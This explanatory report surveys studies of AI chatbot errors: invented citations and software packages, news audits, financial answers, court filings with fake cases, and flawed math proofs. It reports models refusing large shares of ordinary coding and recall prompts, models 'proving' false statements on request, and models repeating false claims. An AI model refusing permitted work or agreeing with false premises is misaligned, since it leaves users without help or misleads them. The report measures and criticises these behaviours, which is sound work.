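GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-4o on the same passages. Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers no more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it got the authors right much more often. The usual mistake was to list the correct first author and then invent the co-authors. A student who has found that the paper exists is unlikely to notice this. Topaz and colleagues didn't check whether each paper supported the passage, so even a fully correct reference could be irrelevant.

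Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers couldn't find. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary writing, because 50 of the 69 passages came from places where a published paper had cited something that didn't exist.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references, compared with about 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Opus 4.8's overall rate was therefore low because it often declined to answer, much as GPT-5-mini's was on SimpleQA. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that declined more than 3% of the time.

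The evidence is mixed on whether web search helps models avoid wrong or invented references. Search greatly reduced these errors on HalluHard, but *GhostCite* found no consistent effect across the models it tested, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that invented references persisted even with web access. Search lets a model copy a reference instead of recalling it, so the benefit probably depends on whether the model looks up each reference or still writes some from memory.

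*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* also describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o suggested references for 10,000 papers. Only 40% to 50% of the suggested references existed, and about 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. Topaz and colleagues had earlier flagged thousands of suspected invented references in published biomedical papers, and lawyers have cited invented cases in court.

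### Software packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a chatbot's code calls for a package that doesn't exist, the program usually fails. An attacker can also register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, which the next person who follows the chatbot's advice will install. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

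In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked whether the software packages named in them existed. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five newer models. In April 2026 each model answered the same prompts, about 20,000 from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 20,000 written by a language model. The table gives the corrected results from November 2026. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes replies in which the model refused or returned no usable code.

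| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Replies with an invented package | Refusals | Replies with an invented package, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

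Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of package mentions that are invented but the lowest share of replies that contain an invented package. It refused almost a third of the prompts, and a refusal can't contain an invented package. Excluding refusals, it drops from first to third on the share of replies. Even that comparison may be unfair, because the prompts it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest. Churilov also ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money.

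The gap between open and commercial models has narrowed. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, had about the same error rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But one leading model isn't comparable with the 2024 average for all open models, and Churilov warns that smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Mistral and Meta may still have rates like those of 2024. The test also left out coding agents, which can look a package up before using it, and the most capable models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

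Commercial models have hardly improved since 2024 at avoiding invented packages. The lowest rate among the five models tested in 2026 is practically the same as GPT-4 Turbo's in 2024, and the other four are close to the 2024 commercial average. All five invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of the five but did worst of ten models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, so a model that rarely invents packages may still invent many references.

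The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker could reach users of several chatbots by registering one of them. Such registrations are rare so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware before the registries removed it.

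### Fixed prompts and changing questions

Churilov reused the 2024 prompts, so new questions can't explain any difference between the two years, but the checking method changed. Spracklen and colleagues compared names with a saved list of packages, while Churilov eventually checked the live registries and removed several kinds of false alarm, such as correct code in which a package's name differs from the name programmers use to load it. These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, but the 2024 figures haven't been corrected in the same way.

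With the older method, the 2026 rates are 4.61% to 6.08%. These are slightly too high, because about 4% of the names the method flagged belonged to packages that were missing from the old list but existed by the time of the test. Removing only those names gives roughly 4.4% to 5.9%, with an average of about 5.3%. On this estimate, all five models did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, and their average was about the same as the 2024 commercial average. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. That would make their measured rates too low, which would strengthen the case that commercial models didn't improve.

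Vectara keeps its articles private, which reduces the risk of leakage, and the harder set can again distinguish between the leading models. But rates from before and after the change can't be compared, and the same is true of the two versions of AA-Omniscience.

Running old and new models together on fresh questions avoids both problems. Vectara did this when it retested many earlier models on the new articles, and Topaz and colleagues did it with 26 models. Newer models may still have an advantage if their training data includes more recent publications. The method also works only while the older models remain available, so it can't replace a fixed test for comparisons over many years.

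## Audits of chatbots as the public uses them

Auditors of public chatbots usually can't retest last year's version, because the company has replaced it. Most use new questions for each audit and put them to the current product. Testing the product catches problems that a test of the model alone would miss, such as the chatbot relying on poorly chosen web pages. But trends are harder to measure, because both the chatbots and the questions change between audits.

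### NewsGuard's false-claim tests

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, has tested chatbots on false news stories since 2024. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the prompts come from the company's database of false claims circulating online. Each round uses ten claims. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes the three prompts NewsGuard writes for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt like one a propagandist might write. Each chatbot therefore gets 30 prompts per round. It can repeat the claim, debunk it or give no real answer, which NewsGuard calls a non-response.

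| Round | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked | Repeated the claim, non-responses left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 | just over 28% | – | – | – |

The August figures for debunking are what remains after subtracting the other two, and the last column is also calculated.

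NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) emphasises that the share of prompts on which chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. The share on which they correctly debunked the claims also rose, from 51% to 65%, because non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which led chatbots to stop declining prompts because their training data was too old and to start relying on whatever they found online, including sites set up to spread propaganda.

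NewsGuard has also used "fail rate" in two senses. Its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the report on the July round, counts both false claims and non-responses as failures. By that definition, the rate fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. A press release that September (NewsGuard, 2025) counted only false claims and announced that the fail rate had doubled. The narrower count is reasonable if a false answer does more harm than no answer. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, perhaps because the prompts they used to decline were harder.

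The rise also depends heavily on which months are compared. The share of false answers jumped from 20% in July 2025 to 35% in August, and the chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month. The list of chatbots changed slightly, but the change in claims probably mattered more. Each round tests only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats on every prompt adds ten points to the rate. The fail rate was 40% in June 2025, when the claims covered subjects such as the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. NewsGuard (2025) explained that accurate reports on fast-moving events were scarce or late, while false versions were widespread.

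NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time in January 2026, a lower rate than in August 2025 but a higher one than in July 2025. NewsGuard again tested 11 chatbots on ten claims in May 2026, but its public summary gives no rate. The series shows no clear trend.

Figures for single chatbots are even less reliable. For August 2025, Euronews (2025) lists false-claim rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 47% for Perplexity. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so these rates correspond to 3, 5, 12 and 14 answers with false claims. Even if the answers were independent, ChatGPT's 40% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Perplexity had repeated no false claims a year earlier, so its increase is too large to be chance, but Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers.

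#### Leading questions without the malicious prompts

In July 2026 NewsGuard helped the American broadcaster NPR run a related test with no malicious prompts. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six chatbots pointed out the false premise.

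Overall, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately somewhere in the text and reach the right conclusion. Partly correct answers counted as failures. Meta AI, for instance, treated a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers as real journalism and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR judged the central claim of each answer without checking every sentence, so a successful debunking could still contain other errors.

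NPR also entered the same questions into ordinary search engines. It counted a search as failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. The chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the search results did, and the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. A chatbot's error rate is little help in deciding whether to use it unless the alternative is measured too, and few of these audits measure the alternative.

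### Ordinary questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested chatbots with questions that audiences had asked for their joint study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added opinions of its own.

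They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, which included misquotation. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included true statements with a missing or irrelevant link. Many of these came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have fallen from 45% to about 34%. The four products had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

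Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In May 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. It also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

Chatbots did better on questions about settled facts. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 14% of answers about where Elon Musk is from. They found them in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had risen as rescuers found more bodies. Most school subjects are closer to settled facts, but 38% of answers to "Is climate change getting better?", which a pupil might well ask, had significant problems.

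#### Two rounds at the BBC

The BBC had run a similar study in December 2024, and comparing its own set of chatbot answers from each round gives some idea of the trend. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be due to chance because the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237.

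Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from Gemini (46% to 25%) and Copilot. ChatGPT didn't improve, which is unsurprising because it ran GPT-4o both times. The BBC also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which may have hidden some progress. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

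#### A larger test with automatic judges

In 2026 the company Forum AI reported a much larger test of news answers in *Introducing NewsBench*. It put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and graded the answers with AI judges, which had been adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. ChatGPT's rate is lower than the 14% rate at which the judges and experts disagreed, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the gap between ChatGPT and the others is large.

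Claude had the lowest error rate of these chatbots in NewsGuard's August 2025 round but nearly the highest in Forum AI's test, while ChatGPT did comparatively better in Forum AI's. The models changed between the two tests, but the tests also measure different things. NewsGuard checks whether a chatbot repeats a specific well-known falsehood. Forum AI counts any wrong detail, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day. A chatbot could be good at rejecting propaganda and still get figures wrong. Forum AI's measure is probably more relevant to someone learning a subject.

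### Different answers on different days

Most auditors ask each question once, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It published the first results of its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark in October 2026. The models were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff marked by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and what Full Fact calls civic responsibility, which includes balance.

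Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. They typically erred by presenting an old policy or figure as current, or by applying a rule from one part of the UK to all four nations. As the report's title suggests, a model could be wrong one day and right the next, but Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

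A chatbot's answer to the same question can change because the software picks each token partly at random, a new search can return different pages, and the company may update the model without notice. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in ten, an auditor who asks it once will usually mark the answer correct. Over hundreds of questions these chance differences average out, so the overall error rate can still be accurate, but the verdict on any one question is unreliable. A teacher who tries a prompt before a lesson can't be sure that the class will see the same explanation.

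Full Fact's earlier work also raised the question of which versions of a chatbot count as the public product. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that a five-month trial, with questions about fake images and other online falsehoods, had found 39 major errors. Google replied that the charity had reached outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers. OpenAI similarly said that its API differs from the ChatGPT that consumers use. The objection is fair if the results are meant to describe those consumer products, but less so if they are meant to describe apps that other companies have built on the same interface.

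### Financial questions marked all or nothing

In September 2026, several headlines said that chatbots get most financial questions wrong, based on *Artificial Authority*, a report by Saturn, a British firm that sells AI to financial advisers. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on topics such as pensions, mortgages and student loans, asking each one five times. Excluding one retired model, 57% of the answers failed.

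An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. A model with a 90% chance of including each item correctly would still fail about 47% of the time on questions that required six items. The failure rate was 88% on hard questions, which combined several tax rules, and 46% on the easiest ones, which needed no calculation.

Most of the failures were omissions, which can cost someone money but aren't hallucinations. Leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline accounted for 18.4% of failures, and other kinds of incomplete answer for 37.1%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated guidance for 2.3%. With a 57% failure rate, these shares imply that about 32% of all answers failed because something was missing, 3.5% because the model invented a rule and 1.3% because the guidance was outdated. Randall doesn't break down the remaining failures,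 which were about 21% of all answers. If each failure had a single cause, between 5% and 25% of all answers failed because of a false statement.

A smaller test by the consumer group Which? gave chatbots accuracy scores from 58% (ChatGPT and Perplexity) to 67% (Gemini). It also found clear hallucinations. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that didn't exist and sent someone with a lost pension to an advice service that had closed.

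Saturn's results are more useful for comparing products. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best paid model, Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time, and the best free model, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed 56%. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82%. Saturn has a commercial reason to show that general chatbots are unreliable, but that wouldn't explain why the free ones failed more often than the paid ones.

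### Court cases with invented citations

Some errors become known only because they cause trouble. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. The list includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed.

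The list tripled in less than ten months. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The legal software firm Vaquill (2026) put it at 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

These cases are good evidence of harm. Courts spent time on arguments that relied on invented citations, and lawyers submitted text they evidently hadn't checked. But the list can't show how often chatbots invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If the use of chatbots for legal work quadrupled while the rate of invented citations halved, the number of bad filings would still double. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more alert to the problem, and some of the newly listed decisions may be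 old ones that Charlotin has only just found. Charlotin notes that the list doesn't cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

Measuring an error rate requires asking a known number of questions. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), did this and found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering. Those rates could fall with the next generation of tools while Charlotin's list keeps growing.

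### Why audits and company tests disagree

The audits usually report higher error rates than the companies do, partly because they test older models. The EBU's journalists tested ChatGPT when its free version ran GPT-4o, and found significant accuracy problems in about a fifth of its answers. OpenAI's own test of GPT-4o with search found major errors in almost the same share. The two studies used different questions and criteria, so the match may be partly luck, but it gives no sign that OpenAI was understating its errors. By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, ChatGPT was running GPT-5, for which OpenAI reported lower error rates.

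People who don't pay may not get the full benefit of a new model. OpenAI's lowest error rates are for versions that reason before they answer, or for the highest effort settings, while the EBU tested free versions because most people use them. Both sets of figures can be accurate, but the EBU's are more relevant to a pupil with a free account.

The choice of prompts can matter even more. In August 2025 ChatGPT repeated false claims in 40% of its answers to NewsGuard, while OpenAI's rates of major errors for GPT-5 on everyday prompts that month were below 12%. NewsGuard's prompts all concerned falsehoods in circulation, and a third of them were malicious. Google objected that questions like those in NPR's test are "rare". If one question in a hundred touched on a false story and a chatbot repeated the story a third of the time, those questions would add only about one wrong answer per 300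 questions.

Companies can also fix their answers to the specific questions an audit reveals. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, those searches stopped producing an AI summary, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. An auditor who reused the same questions would measure these repairs along with any general improvement, much as leaked test questions inflate benchmark scores. NewsGuard avoids this by choosing new claims, but that also causes the large swings between rounds.

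Leading questions are more common in education than Google's objection implies, because learners often build misconceptions into their questions. A pupil might ask why people use only 10% of their brains, or why summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. Chatbots should handle these questions better than the rumours NewsGuard used, because corrections of old scientific misconceptions are easy to find, while there may be none for a story invented last week. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

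## Mathematical explanations: right answers and wrong steps

Anyone who knows enough mathematics can check a solution from the page alone, whereas checking an answer about the news requires a reliable source. Most tests, however, check only the final answer. A chatbot can reach the right answer through a false step, and a pupil who reads the explanation may learn the mistake.

Suppose a pupil asks how to solve

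(x² − 4)/(x − 2) = 5

and the chatbot explains that you divide each term on top by the term below it. x² divided by x is x, and −4 divided by −2 is 2, so the equation becomes x + 2 = 5 and x is 3. The answer is right, and so is the line before it, but the rule is false. The left side simplifies because x² − 4 equals (x − 2)(x + 2), which lets x − 2 cancel. A pupil who tries the chatbot's rule on (x² − 9)/(x − 1) = 4 will get x + 9 = 4 and then x = −5. The solutions are 5 and −1.

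### Checking the steps

That explanation would get full marks on a test of final answers. Catching the false rule requires checking the working. The most direct method is to have experts read every step, but this is slow and expensive. A language model can instead mark the solution against a rubric, a list of the steps that earn or lose marks. The result then depends heavily on the rubric's wording. The explanation above would pass a rubric that required "simplifies the left side to x + 2" but fail one that required the factorisation.

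The strictest method uses a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. The proof has to be written in Lean's own programming language, so Lean checks the code but not any English explanation that comes with it.

Right answers with wrong reasons also turn up in research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent mathematics. One problem was to find the smallest fraction of nodes whose removal is always enough to eliminate every loop in a network of one-way links, where each node has at most four links. The answer is 3/7, and about 10% of attempts got it. These attempts found the right seven-node example, which shows that no smaller fraction will do, but none correctly proved that 3/7 is always enough. Gemini 3 Pro supported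 its answer with an article that doesn't exist. The problem required only the number, so a missing proof doesn't count as an error, but the grader also gave full marks to the answer with the hallucinated article.

### From 5% to 98% on olympiad proofs

Early chatbots often got steps wrong even in school algebra. Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari checked ChatGPT's hints by hand in *Learning Gain Differences between ChatGPT and Human Tutor Generated Algebra Hints* (2023), and only 70% passed.

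Full proofs were much harder. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets six problems for the country's best school mathematicians, with up to seven marks for each proof. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, the best model available before the 2025 contest scored just under 5%, or about 2 of the 42 marks. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. It came out the month after the contest, so leaked solutions could have helped it, but GPT-5.4, from about the time of the contest, scored 95%. The problems and the marking method changed between years, but neither change could plausibly explain a gap of more than 90 points.

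| Model | Contests marked on final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs | Picture problems (Kangaroo 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | – |

A model's score on final answers can be a poor guide to its score on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on final answers but almost 14 points behind it on proofs. The columns cover different problems, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the share of right answers with wrong working.

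Models showed the same weakness on research problems in early 2026. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gave models ten problems from the mathematicians' own research. The Sociable reports that models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs of all ten, and that expert reviewers judged two of them correct. After a second batch of problems, Howlett wrote in Scientific American that the models were useful but "deeply flawed" assistants.

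#### Can a model find the mistake?

The USAMO marking also tests how well models find mistakes in someone else's solution, as tutors do all the time. Three models marked each proof against a rubric, and people then reviewed the marks. The table compares the final marks with what each model would have given on its own.

| Whose proofs | Final mark after human review | Marked by GPT-5.4 | Marked by Claude Opus 4.6 | Marked by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
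|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

All three models marked the good proofs accurately. On the weakest set, Gemini gave about eight marks too many out of 42 and Claude about five, which means they accepted faulty steps. Pupils' work probably resembles the weak proofs more than the good ones, so this leniency matters for teaching.

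GPT-5.4's near-perfect agreement with the final marks probably overstates its accuracy somewhat, because the reviewers could read the models' comments as they worked. For the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that at least one of the three models had caught every error. The rubrics also needed a lot of revision. Gemini 3.1 Pro had drafted them from reference solutions, and some were so rigid that they ruled out small variations on a valid method. Even after revision, small phrasing problems often misled the models. A teacher who asks a chatbot to mark homework would rarely put that much work into the instructions.

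### Research mathematics and the 722 manuscripts

By autumn 2026 models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. In an October 2026 review of AI forecasts, Benjamin Todd put the best score by September at 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by experts. OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's hardest tier. Only final answers are marked, so these scores don't measure the quality of the working.

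New proofs are better evidence of sound working, because mathematicians and proof checkers can go through every step. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best figure of 240. An earlier version had solved ten problems whose main result, according to OpenAI, had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each solution cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven specialists in computer-checked proof write that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026).

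On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%), but the withdrawal rate differs from the error rate. All three withdrawals came from a single slip, so they are closer to one error than three. The count also excludes errors that OpenAI could repair. The company revised another 14 manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some changes repaired proofs or corrected statements, but others clarified assumptions or updated a reference, so not all 14 had contained a mathematical mistake.

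The larger problem is that nobody could have read 722 research papers in a day. A manuscript that no expert has examined adds to the denominator but can't add to the error count. If readers had properly checked only 50 manuscripts by then, three failures would be a rate of 6%. To estimate the true rate, experts would have to check a random sample line by line. Even if they checked 60 and found nothing wrong, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Since OpenAI chose what to publish, the result would apply only to the published manuscripts, not to everything the model wrote.

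#### What the Lean code covers

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results without a formal version.

A successful check in Lean is very strong evidence that a proof is correct, provided that the code states the right theorem. The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a statement can go wrong. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A natural way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, although it would reject any attempted proof. But if a misstated theorem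 happened to be true, a proof of it could pass the check.

Of 290 results with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One manuscript claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean hasn't confirmed the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Xena has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but notes that nobody had done them systematically by mid-November.

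An explanation for a pupil rarely comes with Lean code. Someone could translate the steps into Lean and check them, but would still have to judge whether the translation matched the English.

### Asked to prove something false

In mathematics, a leading question can be a request to justify a wrong answer. The safe response is to point out the mistake.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested whether models identify false statements they are asked to prove. It used 501 statements based on school competition problems from 2025. A model turned each problem into a plausible but false statement, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the results. One original problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asked for a proof that the difference was 40, which is false. A grading model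 then sorted the responses by whether they identified the falsehood, proved the true version without mentioning the change, or "proved" the false one. Its labels matched human labels on 95% of 240 responses.

GPT-5 "proved" 28.5% of the false statements, Gemini 3 Pro 33.1%, o4-mini 46.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1%. Lack of ability explains only part of this, because the models often attempted the proof even though they could have found the error. When GPT-5 could solve the true version of a proof problem, it still "proved" the false version 21% of the time, compared with 47% when it couldn't. Even a small open model could disprove most of the false statements when the researchers asked it to.

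#### Research claims that turned out to be false

MathArena has run a harder version of the test, BrokenArXiv, since early 2026. It first used altered versions of results from new research papers. Since August it has used claims that a new paper refutes, such as a conjecture with a counterexample. Models are asked to try to prove the false claim without internet access. Any proof they offer must be wrong, so the grader can score the response without following the mathematics.

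GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the March edition, at only 37%, although admitting that it had no proof would have earned full marks. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to the maximum on that edition. On the August edition, it claimed no false proofs in 168 responses. It identified the claim as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove the claim in the other 91. Astra also helped select the August claims, though a person reviewed them.

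A model could avoid false proofs by never claiming to have proved anything, so Dekoninck and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1 Sol the true counterpart of each of 53 false claims, twice. It claimed a full proof in 66% of responses to the true statements and 2% of responses to the false ones. Nobody checked the proofs of the true statements, so 66% isn't a success rate, but the difference shows that the model wasn't simply refusing to claim proofs. In four responses, all about the same question, it misjudged whether the statement was true. Each time it relied on a theorem published in 1996, to which a newer paper had found a counterexample.

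Other current models are far less reliable. Under the present rules, a response earns three points for identifying the claim as false, two for reporting a failed attempt to prove it, and none for a false proof. A model that always reported failure would therefore score 67%.

| Model | BrokenArXiv, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8% |
| *Always admitting failure* | *66.7%* |
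| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.8% |

Gemini 4 Argon scored below this baseline even though it got 83% of MathArena's final-answer questions right that month, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5. Skill at mathematics and willingness to say that a claim is wrong can evidently develop separately, as can knowledge and willingness to abstain in tests of recall.

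The wording of the request matters too. In an experiment with the March claims, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro both the false statements and the true originals, and asked it to judge whether each was true or false. It judged 81% of the true statements correctly but only 61% of the false ones. A pupil who asks whether an answer is right may therefore get a better response than one who asks why it is right, but the model will still tend to agree.

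### School problems that need a diagram

The recent test closest to an ordinary classroom used 34 problems from an American curriculum for grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14), none of which can be solved from the text alone. In *Representing Image-Required Mathematics for Intelligent Textbooks*, Croteau and Heffernan gave each problem to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with its diagram in each of five forms. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,020 scored runs. Each percentage below comes from 102 runs.

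| Form of the diagram | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original textbook image | 55.9% | 87.3% |
| Clean redrawing of the image | 63.7% | 94.1% |
| Written description | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| SVG code (a text format for drawings) | 91.2% | 100% |
| Python script that redraws the diagram | 96.1% | 100% |

With the original images, GPT-5 got 44% of the answers wrong. GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months later, got 13% wrong, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 24%. This is a fair comparison between generations because the problems, instructions and scoring were the same, but 34 hand-picked problems can't give a precise error rate for the whole curriculum.

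Both models could do nearly all of the mathematics when given the diagram's contents in words or code, so most of their errors came from misreading the diagram. GPT-5 did worst on problems that involved measuring against a scale (25% correct) or counting objects (40%). It correctly answered every problem with a table or an equation-like diagram.

However, the written descriptions also included some of what the pupil was supposed to work out. In one problem, the pupil has to use a scale drawing to decide how many customers should sit at a square table. The description gave the length of the table's side as about 2.5 feet, which the pupil is supposed to measure. The people who prepared the descriptions could see the answers, although they left them out. Part of the improvement therefore came from a person reading the diagram rather than from the change of format. A clean redrawing, which reveals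 less of the solution, helped much less, and it made both models less accurate on one problem with a ruler.

At least with older models, pupils are better off typing out the lengths and labels than relying on a photograph. That doesn't help a pupil who struggles to read the diagram.

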